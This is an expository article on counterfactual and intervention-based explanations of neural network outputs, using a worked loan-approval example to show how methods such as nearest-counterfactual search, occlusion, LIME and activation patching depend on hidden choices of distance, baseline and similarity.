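# Counterfactual and intervention-based explanations of neural network outputs, and the similarity between inputs they assume

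## How changing an input or an internal value explains an output

Counterfactual and intervention-based explanations show why a neural network produced a particular output by changing something and running the network again. The change may be to the input (deleting a word, greying out a patch of an image, raising an income figure) or to one of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If the output changes, these methods attribute the original result partly to the item that was changed. Lenders can use them to tell rejected applicants what would have got them the loan, and researchers use them to locate the parts of a language model that carry out a task.

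*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into one framework and traces their reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one respect and attributes the difference in outcome to that respect. There are usually many ways to change one thing, each producing a different second case, and deciding which case makes a fair comparison is a judgement about similarity. Methods differ on this judgement, often without stating it, and there is no agreement on whether the training data, the network or anything else determines the right choice.

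### A loan network small enough to work by hand

A neural network computes a function in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, and each number (or group of numbers, such as a patch of pixels) is a feature. A unit in the first layer multiplies the features by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results. The activation of a unit or layer is its value on a given input. The last layer outputs a score, such as a credit score or the log-probability of a word.

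An attribution is a score for how much one feature, or one internal component, contributed to an output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write φᵢ(x) for the attribution of feature i of input x and γₖ(x) for that of component k. They argue that feature and component attribution methods use the same techniques, although separate research communities developed them.

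Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of Nora, who earns $40,000 a year and applies for a mortgage. An algorithm turns her down, and the explanation she gets is that with an income of $60,000 she would have received the loan. A made-up network with two features, income and existing debt (both in thousands of dollars), reproduces her case. Between input and output it has two hidden units, here called surplus and burden:

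- surplus = max(0, income − debt)
- burden = max(0, debt − 10)
- score = surplus − burden − 30

The lender approves any score of zero or above. Suppose Nora has a debt of 20. Then her surplus is 20, her burden is 10 and her score is −20. (Units in a real network come without helpful names.)

The lender would have approved Nora's application if her income were 60 or her debt were 10, since either change brings the score to exactly zero. Even with the same network, which approved application is nearest to hers depends on the choice of distance, a function that gives a number for how far apart two inputs are. If the distance adds up the dollars changed, the application with the lower debt is nearer, at 10 rather than 20. If it counts each dollar of debt as three dollars of income, perhaps because debt is harder to change, the one with the higher income is nearer, at 20 rather than 30. If it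 is the ordinary straight-line distance on a graph of the two features, the nearest approved application has an income of 44 and a debt of 12, and is about 8.9 away from Nora's.

To measure the effect of Nora's income, we can hide it, but the network still needs a number in its place. Replacing it with 0 lowers the score from −20 to −40, so her real income seems to have helped her by 20 points. Replacing it with 50, which we suppose is the average applicant's income, raises the score to −10, so her income seems to have hurt her by 10. The value used to represent a missing feature is called the baseline (it can also be a whole distribution of values), and here the choice of baseline determines whether income seems to count for or against her. Both figures are correct, since the first compares Nora with someone who earns nothing and the second compares her with someone who earns the average.

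We can also change a value inside the network. If we set the burden unit to 0 and leave surplus at 20, the score becomes −10, so the burden unit was lowering Nora's score by 10 points. An intervention sets a feature or activation to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Setting burden to 0 is also an ablation, because it removes the information the unit carried.

The new value can also be copied from another applicant's run, a method called activation patching. The other applicant's run is the source run, and Nora's is the target run. Suppose the source applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 15, which give a surplus of 45, a burden of 5 and a score of 10. Copying that surplus into Nora's run raises her score to 5, enough for approval, while copying the burden raises it only to −15. This suggests that surplus accounts for the different decisions, but the result depends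 on the source applicant. If the source is instead an approved applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 10, copying the surplus raises Nora's score to −5 and copying the burden raises it to −10, so neither unit is enough by itself.

### Three choices behind every method

Each of these calculations specified what to change, what to change it to, and how to turn the resulting change in output into an explanation. Covert and colleagues sort methods by three slightly different choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines (such as the prediction or the error), and how it summarises each feature's influence. Their framework covers only the removal of input features. When internal activations can be changed too, what to change becomes a separate choice.

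Four of the methods in the table below work as follows. Occlusion is the change made to Nora's income above; in images, it covers one patch at a time. LIME switches random sets of features on and off, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as attributions. Shapley values come from game theory and treat features as players in a team. A feature's attribution is its average contribution when it joins each possible subset of the others. Integrated gradients moves gradually from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way.

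| Method | What changes | What it changes to | How the output change counts | Similarity assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-counterfactual search | Any input features | The closest values that give a chosen output | The altered input is itself the explanation | The distance ranks altered inputs correctly |
| Occlusion | One feature or image patch | A fixed fill, such as zeros or grey | Change in output score | The filled input is the original minus one thing |
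| LIME | Random sets of features | Default values or random draws | Coefficients of a fitted linear model | The chosen neighbourhood contains the relevant alternatives |
| Shapley values | Every subset of features | Usually draws from a baseline distribution | Average contribution over subsets | The draws stand fairly for absence, even with most features gone |
| Integrated gradients | All features together | Points on a line from baseline to input | Gradients accumulated along the line | The points in between are sensible inputs |
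| Ablation | An internal component | A fixed or sampled activation | Change in output score | The new state is the old one minus that component's information |
| Activation patching | An internal component | Its activation in a source run | Shift in the target run's output | Source and target differ only in the respect under study |

Even a method as simple as occlusion requires choosing a fill value for the covered pixels. Zhang and colleagues describe occlusion as covering pixels with grey squares, while Covert and colleagues list its fill as zeros. These fills are the same only if zero represents grey on the pixel scale. If zero represents black, they produce different images and can give different attributions.

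The last column also matters for a mathematical reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework, published by Han and colleagues in 2022, in which an explanation is a simple model g that approximates the network f in some neighbourhood of the input x. Eight well-known methods fit this description, including occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (a widely used approximation to Shapley values). They differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss function that measures how poorly g approximates f. The neighbourhood defines which inputs count as close to x, so a good part of the disagreement between methods explaining the same prediction may come from different assumptions about similarity.

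Approximations can add further assumptions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. A common approximation multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the two inputs by a gradient averaged over points on the straight line between those inputs. The result therefore depends on blends of the two real inputs as well as the inputs themselves.

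Such a blend can be close to real inputs without being a reasonable input itself. Almost any random grid of pixels looks like static, and photographs occupy a very small part of the space of possible grids. The region of input space where real data lie is called the data manifold. Two photographs can both lie on it while their halfway blend lies off it, even though the blend is closer to each photograph than they are to each other. Similarly, an applicant with no income and $20,000 of debt may be rare among people who apply for mortgages.

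### Similar worlds and rewritten equations

Philosophers studied what makes a counterfactual true long before anyone used counterfactuals to explain neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Smart find two philosophical accounts behind the machine-learning work. One compares the actual world with similar possible worlds, and it dominates the literature on counterfactual explanations. The other uses causal models and is more common in work on fairness. Both broadly involve deciding what stays fixed, changing the antecedent (the "if" part), and checking what happens to the consequent (the "then" part).

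Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the similarity account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out a version in which a selection function f takes a world w and a proposition p and returns the worlds most similar to w in which p is true. "If p had been the case, q would have been" is true at w when q is true in every world in f(w, p).

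Adding a condition to the antecedent of a true counterfactual can make it false, because the most similar worlds may then be different ones. "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have got the loan" is true of the small network when her debt stays at 20. It becomes false if "and owed $30,000" is added to the antecedent, because the score is then back at −20.

Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about what happens when several worlds are equally similar to the actual one. Suppose a dollar of debt counts as much as two dollars of income. Then raising Nora's income by 20 is as large a change as cutting her debt by 10. Stalnaker allows at most one most-similar world, so one of these changes must count as nearer. Lewis allows several, and Nora owes less in only one of the two nearest worlds. On his account, it is therefore false that she would have owed less if her application had been acceptable, and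 also false that she would not have owed less. A program that returns a single nearest counterfactual input in such a case in effect follows Stalnaker, with its tie-breaking rule choosing the world.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines counterfactuals with equations instead of possible worlds (*Structural counterfactuals*, 2013). A structural model M has background variables U, which are set outside the model, and variables V, each with an equation that computes it from the others. To find what Y would have been had X been x, we replace the equation for X with the constant x and solve the altered model, Mₓ, for Y. This is written Yₓ(u) = Y_{Mₓ}(u), where u stands for the background conditions of the case. If those conditions are uncertain, the calculation has three steps: abduction updates their probabilities given what happened, action replaces the equation, and prediction computes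 the result.

A trained network is already a set of equations. If its input is known and it involves no randomness, the abduction step is unnecessary. Forcing the burden unit to zero followed Pearl's procedure exactly, by replacing the equation that computes burden with the constant zero and recomputing the score.

Pearl thinks counterfactuals don't need a measure of similarity between worlds, because they rest on the mechanisms that produce events. The only minimal change he needs is to replace one equation in the model with a constant. Similarities can be read into the procedure afterwards, he writes, but "they are not basic to the analysis." His example is the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." A naive reading of similarity would make this false, because a world in which someone had also disconnected the switch, preventing the war, looks more like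 ours. In the structural model, pressing the button leaves the switch connected. There has been a long dispute over what similarity should mean if looking alike is the wrong test. Pearl does show that his procedure can be redescribed in terms of similar worlds, if worlds with the same history up to the intervention count as equally similar and probability is spread among them in proportion to what they had before.

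This is a good argument, but it assumes that somebody has already named the value x. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, explains that the operation is defined for "had X been x₁" but not for "had X been x₁ or x₂" or "had X not been x₁". He illustrates this with taxi drivers and three restaurants. Ten per cent of drivers take everyone to restaurant 3. The rest go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and to restaurant 2 otherwise. If a driver is told to avoid restaurant 1, the chance of ending up at restaurant 2 depends on how the driver chooses between the other two, which the instruction does not specify. The chance is one half if the choice follows the drivers' overall use of restaurants 2 and 3, which is equal, but nine in ten if each driver keeps to their own habits.

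Two of the questions about Nora, "had her income been hidden" and "had her application been acceptable", don't specify which income or application to use instead. That value has to be chosen using a baseline or a distance before anyone can rewrite an equation, and the choice again depends on similarity. Overwriting a hidden unit also requires a value, which comes from a chosen ablation value or a source run.

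### What the network would output and what the world would be like

"If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have got the loan" can be a claim about the network or about Nora. As a claim about the network, it means that the score reaches zero when the income entry is changed to 60 and the rest of the form stays the same. Anyone with access to the network can compute the score exactly for any input by running it. As a claim about Nora, it describes what would have happened if she had been better paid. Better-paid people may borrow more, so she might have owed $30,000, in which case the lender would still have turned her down. Running the network cannot show whether she would have borrowed the money.

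Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, distinguishes three things: what caused a model to give its output, how the features it encodes affect each other in society, and what a person can change. An explanation can correctly identify what caused the output and still be poor advice. The form does not record whether Nora could get a raise of $20,000, or what else would have to change for her to get one.

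Answering the question about the world requires a causal model of the world, but *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) notes that data almost never determine a single one. Even with such a model, someone must still decide which real actions count as its interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts what will happen if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A, and she accepts the experiment only once the results match her prediction. If an action counts as the right intervention only when it produces the predicted result, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues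 prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that meets four seemingly natural requirements is circular in this sense, and then examine alternatives that drop at least one requirement.

Inside a network, it is much easier to match the change made to the change described, because overwriting a number in the computer's memory is itself the intervention. The match is harder to make when someone describes that number as a fact about a person. A lender could add a field for race to Nora's form, train a network on it, change the entry and compute the new score exactly. But whether Nora could exist with only her race changed depends on what race is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that social categories often cannot be manipulated in this way.

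## Searching for the nearest input that changes the output

Nora's lender could have described any approved application to her, and it chose one with an income of $60,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that a program should make this choice by searching for the approved application nearest to the real one. They wanted people to be able to understand and contest automated decisions, and to know what to change next time, without needing an explanation of the model's internals. Many later methods use the same search and differ only in how they measure distance.

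### What the search minimises

Training adjusts a network's weights while the examples stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves. Given an actual input x, a network f and a desired output y′, the search looks for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the network's output on x′ is from the desired output y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. The weight λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to distance. Because the objective is maximized over λ, it grows without limit if the output differs from y′ at all. The solution is therefore the input closest to x for which the network outputs exactly y′.

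A program can't set λ to infinity, so it solves for x′ at a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough. Nora needs 20 more points. If d is the squared straight-line distance, λ = 1 produces an application 3.3 points short of approval, λ = 10 leaves it 0.4 short and λ = 100 leaves it 0.04 short. The optimiser follows gradients from a starting point, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step gives a worse result although a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

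As a first choice of distance, to be refined for each task, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To compute it, take the feature's median over the dataset, work out how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those gaps. For five people earning 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200 thousand dollars, the median is 40, the gaps are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 160, and the median gap is 10. A change of $10,000 then counts as one unit of distance. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 67, almost entirely because of the one high earner.

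The distance formula divides by each feature's median gap, so it fails when that gap is zero, as it is for any feature on which more than half the people share a value. This includes every yes/no feature unless the split is exactly even, so any implementation needs a substitute scale for such features.

Adding up the changes feature by feature also treats the features as if they varied independently. Wachter and colleagues admit this and offer a partial defence. A counterfactual can help someone check their file for mistakes, and mistakes in different entries may well be independent. If errors in feature k follow a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell curve) with scale MADₖ, the most probable set of errors that would account for the decision is the one with the smallest d. This is a decent argument for using d to audit a file, but it gives no reason to think that d measures how hard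 it would be for Nora to earn more.

### The same students under three distances

To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features: their earlier grade average, their law school admission test score, and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change to make the predicted grade exactly 0, which is average. For the two students with above-average predictions, this meant lowering the prediction.

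In the first runs, race could take any value, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for it. The search was then run once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and the nearer of the two solutions was kept. The paper calls the results hybrid counterfactuals. The table lists the grade average and then the test score for each, and race is 0 in all of them.

| Student (grades, test, race) | Predicted score | Squared distance, unscaled | Squared distance, scaled | Absolute distance, scaled by MAD |
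|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0, white | 0.17 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0, white | 0.54 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3.3, 28.0, black | −0.77 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 2.4, 28.5, black | −0.83 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 2.7, 18.3, white | −0.57 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The unscaled distance treats one grade point as equal to one test point, although grade averages cover a much narrower range. As a result, the second student's average falls from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6, while the test score barely moves. With scaling, most of the change is in the test score, and with the absolute distance, grades don't change at all. (The printed formula for the scaled squared distance divides by the standard deviation where one would expect the variance, so it still depends on the units.) Although the network is the same in all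 three columns, a student would conclude from the unscaled distance that their grades had decided the prediction, and from the other two that their test score had.

For both black students, the explanation includes a change of race. Wachter and colleagues point out that this shows that the prediction depends on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that the prediction is independent of it. If changing race counted as a large enough distance, the nearest counterfactual for these students would change only their grades or test score, which would hide the dependence.

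### The linear case

When the score is linear, a formula gives the nearest change and shows how it depends on the choice of distance. Suppose the score is w·x, where w lists the weight of each feature, and the applicant needs a gain of g. Let Δ be the change to the input, with squared length ΔᵀMΔ, where M is a positive definite matrix, so every nonzero change has positive length. The identity matrix gives ordinary straight-line distance. Larger diagonal entries make changes to the corresponding features count for more, and nonzero off-diagonal entries make how much a change to one feature adds to the squared length depend on changes to other features.

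We want the shortest Δ with w·Δ = g. At that point the gradient of the squared length, 2MΔ, must be a multiple of w, because otherwise we could slide along the set of changes that gain exactly g and find a shorter one. So Δ = tM⁻¹w for some number t, and the condition w·Δ = g fixes t. The nearest change is

Δ = g M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

Nora's score is linear near her application, and a dollar of repaid debt adds twice as many points as a dollar of extra income. If we take income and debt repaid as the two features and measure everything in tens of thousands, w = (1, 2) and g = 2.

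- With M equal to the identity, Δ = (0.4, 0.8). Nora should earn $4,000 more and repay $8,000, which is the straight-line answer found earlier.
- With 1 and 16 on the diagonal of M, a change in debt counts as four times as far as the same change in income, and Δ = (1.6, 0.2). Now she should earn $16,000 more and repay $2,000.
- With M⁻¹ having ones on its diagonal and −0.8 off it, Δ is about (−0.67, 1.33). She should earn about $6,700 less and repay $13,300.

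The third answer reverses the advice on income, even though more income always raises Nora's score. This M would suit a population in which people with lower incomes also tend to owe less. Someone with less income and less debt than Nora then counts as similar to her, and someone with the same income and much less debt is unusual. The reversal requires the score to stay linear. In Nora's actual network, the burden unit reaches zero when her debt falls to $10,000, and the nearest approved application under the same M is at that corner, with her income unchanged.

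How far can the distance push the answer? Take any direction v that raises the score at all, so that w·v is positive, and define

M = wwᵀ/(w·v) + I − vvᵀ/(v·v)

Multiplying M by v gives w, so M⁻¹w = v and the nearest change is a multiple of v. M is also positive definite, because its last two terms give zero length only to multiples of v, and its first term gives those a positive length. Every direction that raises the score is therefore the direction of the nearest change under some distance in this family. For v = (3, −1), the nearest change is (6, −2), which means Nora would have to earn $60,000 more and borrow another $20,000. Since wᵀM⁻¹w is always positive, the nearest change raises the score under every M. The network therefore limits the nearest change to half of the possible directions, and the choice of M determines which of those it takes.

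Rescaling features one at a time has a more limited effect. If M is diagonal, each feature still moves in the direction set by its own weight, and only the relative sizes of the changes differ. The advice can reverse only if features interact in the distance.

The formula also explains the strange law-school results. Judging by the published figures, the network seems to be almost linear for these students. Its predicted score rises by about 0.09 for each grade point and 0.034 for each test point, and falls by about 0.58 when the race entry changes from 0 to 1. With these weights and M equal to the identity, the formula reproduces all the unscaled counterfactuals to within about 0.2. The unscaled distance moves grades about two and a half times as far as test scores because a grade point has about two and a half times the weight of a test point. By the same estimate, changing the race entry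 from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted score by as much as losing about 17 test points.

Absolute distance, by contrast, puts the whole change on one feature when the score is linear. Raising the score by one point through feature k alone adds 1/(|wₖ| MADₖ) to the distance, so the nearest input changes only the feature with the largest |wₖ| MADₖ, which for the law students is the test score. Wachter and colleagues favour this distance because an explanation that changes one thing is easy to state. But the person who receives it may conclude that grades did not count, because the explanation doesn't mention them.

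### Adversarial examples

Searching for the nearest input that changes the output can also produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. DeepFool, one method for making them, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the class the network assigns it, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name."

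The linear formula may explain why the nearest counterfactual of an image looks uninformative. Under straight-line distance, if n features all have weights of the same size c, each feature moves by g/(nc). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so each one needs to move only 1/75,000 as far as it would if there were two features. Together, these tiny changes are enough to change the class. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to linearity, while Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient and argued that adversarial examples lie just outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network uses patterns that predict the class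 in the training data but that people do not use. If they are right, the speckled image accurately shows what the network responds to, but people cannot interpret it.

There are at least two proposals for what distinguishes the loan advice from the speckled image. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be, and that it only has to be close enough to the original input to deceive, while a counterfactual should be as close as possible. He imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The approval is a mistake because her ability to repay has not changed. An explanation that she needed a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan involves no such mistake.

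Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and Explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and look for the difference in what the input features mean to people. People reason with concepts such as income and debt, but not with single pixels. They argue that explaining deep networks will therefore require working out what the hidden layers represent. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular algorithms for generating the two are equivalent, and bound the distance between their solutions in other cases.

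Freiesleben's criterion works well for handwritten digits, because a person can look at the altered image and say which digit it is. It is harder to apply to loans, since nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with Nora's debt and $60,000 a year would have repaid. It also classifies an altered input only after the search has found it, and a single input can be both the nearest counterfactual and misclassified. Browne and Swift's answer explains why loan advice reads like an explanation, but the pet example is a problem for it, because "two more pets" is meaningful. Neither criterion guides the optimiser's search. To avoid speckled images, the search needs a different distance or a restriction on which inputs it may consider, and Wachter and colleagues say that a solution has to come from a world that is possible as well as close.

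### Offering several counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual may involve changing something the person cannot change, when a slightly more distant one would have helped. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several. Their random restarts can find these with little extra computation, because different starting points can lead to different local minima, and each minimum that reaches the target is another counterfactual.

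Whether restarting the search produces different counterfactuals depends on the shape of the network's function. With a linear score and a squared distance, the objective has only one minimum, so every restart returns the same advice, even if other changes would also lead to approval. DiCE, a widely used program, searches for a set of counterfactuals and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences among them. This requires another judgement of similarity, about when two pieces of advice differ enough to be worth giving separately. For example, an applicant gains little from being told both to raise their income by $19,000 and to raise it by $20,000, although these are different inputs.

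A set of counterfactuals can at least show the reader that there was a choice. If Nora hears that either $20,000 more income or $10,000 less debt would have been enough, she can decide for herself which is nearer. But she still sees only the options that the program selected using its own distances.

### When the search misses the nearest input

The discussion so far has assumed that the search finds the nearest input that changes the output. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest model owner could exploit a search that fails to do so. In the paper's scenario, an auditor checks a model for discrimination by comparing how far, on average, rejected members of two groups are from their counterfactuals. The owner wants the averages to match during the audit while secretly giving rejected members of one group a much easier way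 to be accepted.

The owner trains the network in two stages. The first finds a small perturbation, a fixed list of changes to the features, that moves rejected members of the favoured group to inputs the network accepts. The second keeps the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights so that ordinary searches find changes of about the same size for both groups, while searches that start from perturbed inputs end close by. Both stages also keep the network accurate. In one example on loan data, changing a man's age by half a year was enough for the search to find a smaller change that would get him accepted.

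The largest effect came with Wachter's algorithm on a dataset for predicting violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.68 for majority-black communities and 35.31 for the others, so the model would have passed the audit. With the perturbation, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.76, a twentyfold reduction. The modified network's accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 for an unmodified one. DiCE and two other methods were also vulnerable on this dataset, with distances falling by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, distances fell by a factor of about two for all four methods.

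Slack and colleagues measure both distances from the community's real data, so an input that the search finds after the perturbation is also a valid counterfactual for the unperturbed community. A counterfactual was available at an average distance of 1.76, but the auditor's search returned one about 35 away. The search was therefore not returning the nearest counterfactual under the auditor's distance measure, though the measure itself may have been reasonable.

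Adding random noise to the starting point cut the reduction from twentyfold to 1.2 times, although that network's accuracy was only 75.3 per cent. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, but the smaller network was also less accurate. Slack and colleagues call for methods that are guaranteed to find the optimum.

### Exact searches

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that finding a distance-based counterfactual is NP-hard, even when the classifier is a known Boolean formula. Probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case, which is why most programs use only a local search. Exact methods exist, but so far they work only on small models.

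In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) translate a classifier into constraints and pass these to a solver that can prove whether an input with given properties exists. One of their two kinds of explanation follows the closest-world account directly. It lists all the nearest inputs that have a different class, joined by "or", so it keeps ties as Lewis's account does, unlike a program that returns only one input.

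The distance here is Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. In their example, a classifier with three yes/no features outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 or the third is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. Changing either the second or the third feature to 1 flips the output, so the explanation is that the output would have been 1 if either of those features had been 1.

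Hamming distance suits yes/no features, but it ignores how much a feature changes. For Nora, incomes of $60,000 and $10 million are both one change away. If features can take any value, there may be infinitely many nearest inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore tested this method only on tree ensembles, models made of many small decision trees, whose thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals. The search still ran past its five-minute limit on 428 of 3,755 predictions. In the runs that finished, the median number of nearest inputs was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

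Their other kind, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, is defined without a distance. It lists features to change, their new values, and other features that must keep their present values. The set of features to change is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. The solver guarantees the new class whatever values the remaining features take. For (1, 0, 0), one such explanation is to set the second feature to 1 and keep the first at 1, whatever the third is. Another is to set the third to 1, whatever the others are.

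The algorithm starts by allowing every feature to change. For each feature in turn, it uses the solver to check whether the class could still change if this feature, too, kept its actual value. If so, it fixes the feature at that value. The remaining features are the ones to change. The algorithm then takes the altered input and frees the unchanged features one at a time, wherever the solver can prove that the new class would still be guaranteed. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always works, because the changed features always belong to some minimal set of values that guarantees the new class. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, though each check may be hard.

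This removes the numerical distance but keeps a weaker comparison, in which changing income alone is a smaller change than changing both income and debt. The definition does not rank changing income alone against changing debt alone, so which one the program reports depends on the order in which it tests the features. The definition also allows the solver to choose an income of $10 million. An optional refinement can minimise the size of the change, but this requires a measure of size.

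On 21 tabular datasets, the method explained all 3,755 predictions by small neural networks (with at most 1,121 parameters), and its median explanation changed a single feature. An implementation of Wachter's method changed a median of 15 features on the same networks. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because Wachter's method minimises a scaled absolute distance, whereas they counted changed features. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary optimiser may not find the sparse solutions that minimising absolute distance should produce in theory. The guarantees were narrower for neural networks than for tree ensembles, because on average only 17 per cent of the features were free to vary, compared with 58 per cent for the ensembles.

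### Axioms and the ranking they leave open

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that one might want from a counterfactual method, for classifiers whose features have finitely many values, and prove which combinations are possible. For example, no method can satisfy all three of Success (it always returns an explanation), Novelty (it builds the explanation only from values that the actual input lacks), and Strong Validity (any input with those values gets a different class).

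Their running example is a classifier that picks an outing. It chooses the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. "If your friend had liked skiing, it would have chosen the mountain" is true of that day. But liking skiing does not rule out the cinema in general, because on a mild day the classifier would still choose the cinema for that friend.

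If we weaken the guarantee so that the new values only have to change the class of the actual input when everything else stays the same, all three requirements become compatible. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method meets them exactly when it ranks every possible set of feature values, places those that are new and change the class above all the others, and returns the top one. Every method that minimises a distance belongs to this family, whichever distance it uses. As with the matrix M in the linear case, requiring the output to change excludes the candidates that fail but doesn't determine how to rank the ones that succeed.

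Another of their five types of explanation needs no ranking. A necessary reason is a set of the input's current values such that changing all of them, to any other values, always changes the class. "If it had not been hot, the classifier would not have chosen the beach" is one, and it doesn't depend on whether mild or freezing is closer to hot. Amgoud and Cooper think people may prefer such explanations because they are short. However, some inputs have no necessary reason, such as the freezing day with the friend who likes reading. Changing only the weather to mild still gives the cinema, as does changing only the friend's preference to climbing, and changing both still gives the cinema if the day is mild and the friend likes skiing.

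## Scoring features by removing or replacing them

The nearest counterfactual can leave out a feature that the network uses, as it did with the law students' grades under the absolute distance. Attribution methods avoid this by giving every feature a score, which they compute by replacing feature values and running the network again.

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

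### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability an image classifier gave to the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. They concluded that the network was locating the dog and not relying only on the background.

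As an algorithm, occlusion takes an image x, a network f and a patch size. For each position it builds a mask M, with zeros over the patch and ones elsewhere, and runs the network on x⊙M, the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel. It then adds to every covered pixel the score

1 − f(x⊙M) / f(x)

If covering a patch cuts the predicted probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the score of each pixel in the patch increases by 0.75, which is the drop divided by the original probability. The version in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) finally divides each pixel's score by the sum of all the scores in the map.

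Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so a patch of zeros in their network would be a piece of that average image, probably close to grey. In a network where zero means black, covering part of a black dog with zeros would change very little. Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Patch size also matters. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a good trade-off between a sharp map and a smooth one. This recommendation is based on how the map looks, and a map can look good without showing what the network uses.

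Covering one patch at a time also misses redundancy. If a network can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, covering one leaves the other visible, so both may score close to zero.

### LIME

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, changes many features at once. It makes random variations z of the input x by deleting words, greying out regions of an image or drawing new numbers, and records the network's output for each. Then it fits a linear model g to those outputs by minimising

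Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The penalty Ω(g) keeps g simple, and g's coefficients are the attributions. The kernel π(z) gives more weight to variations near x. A common choice is π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²), where d is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.

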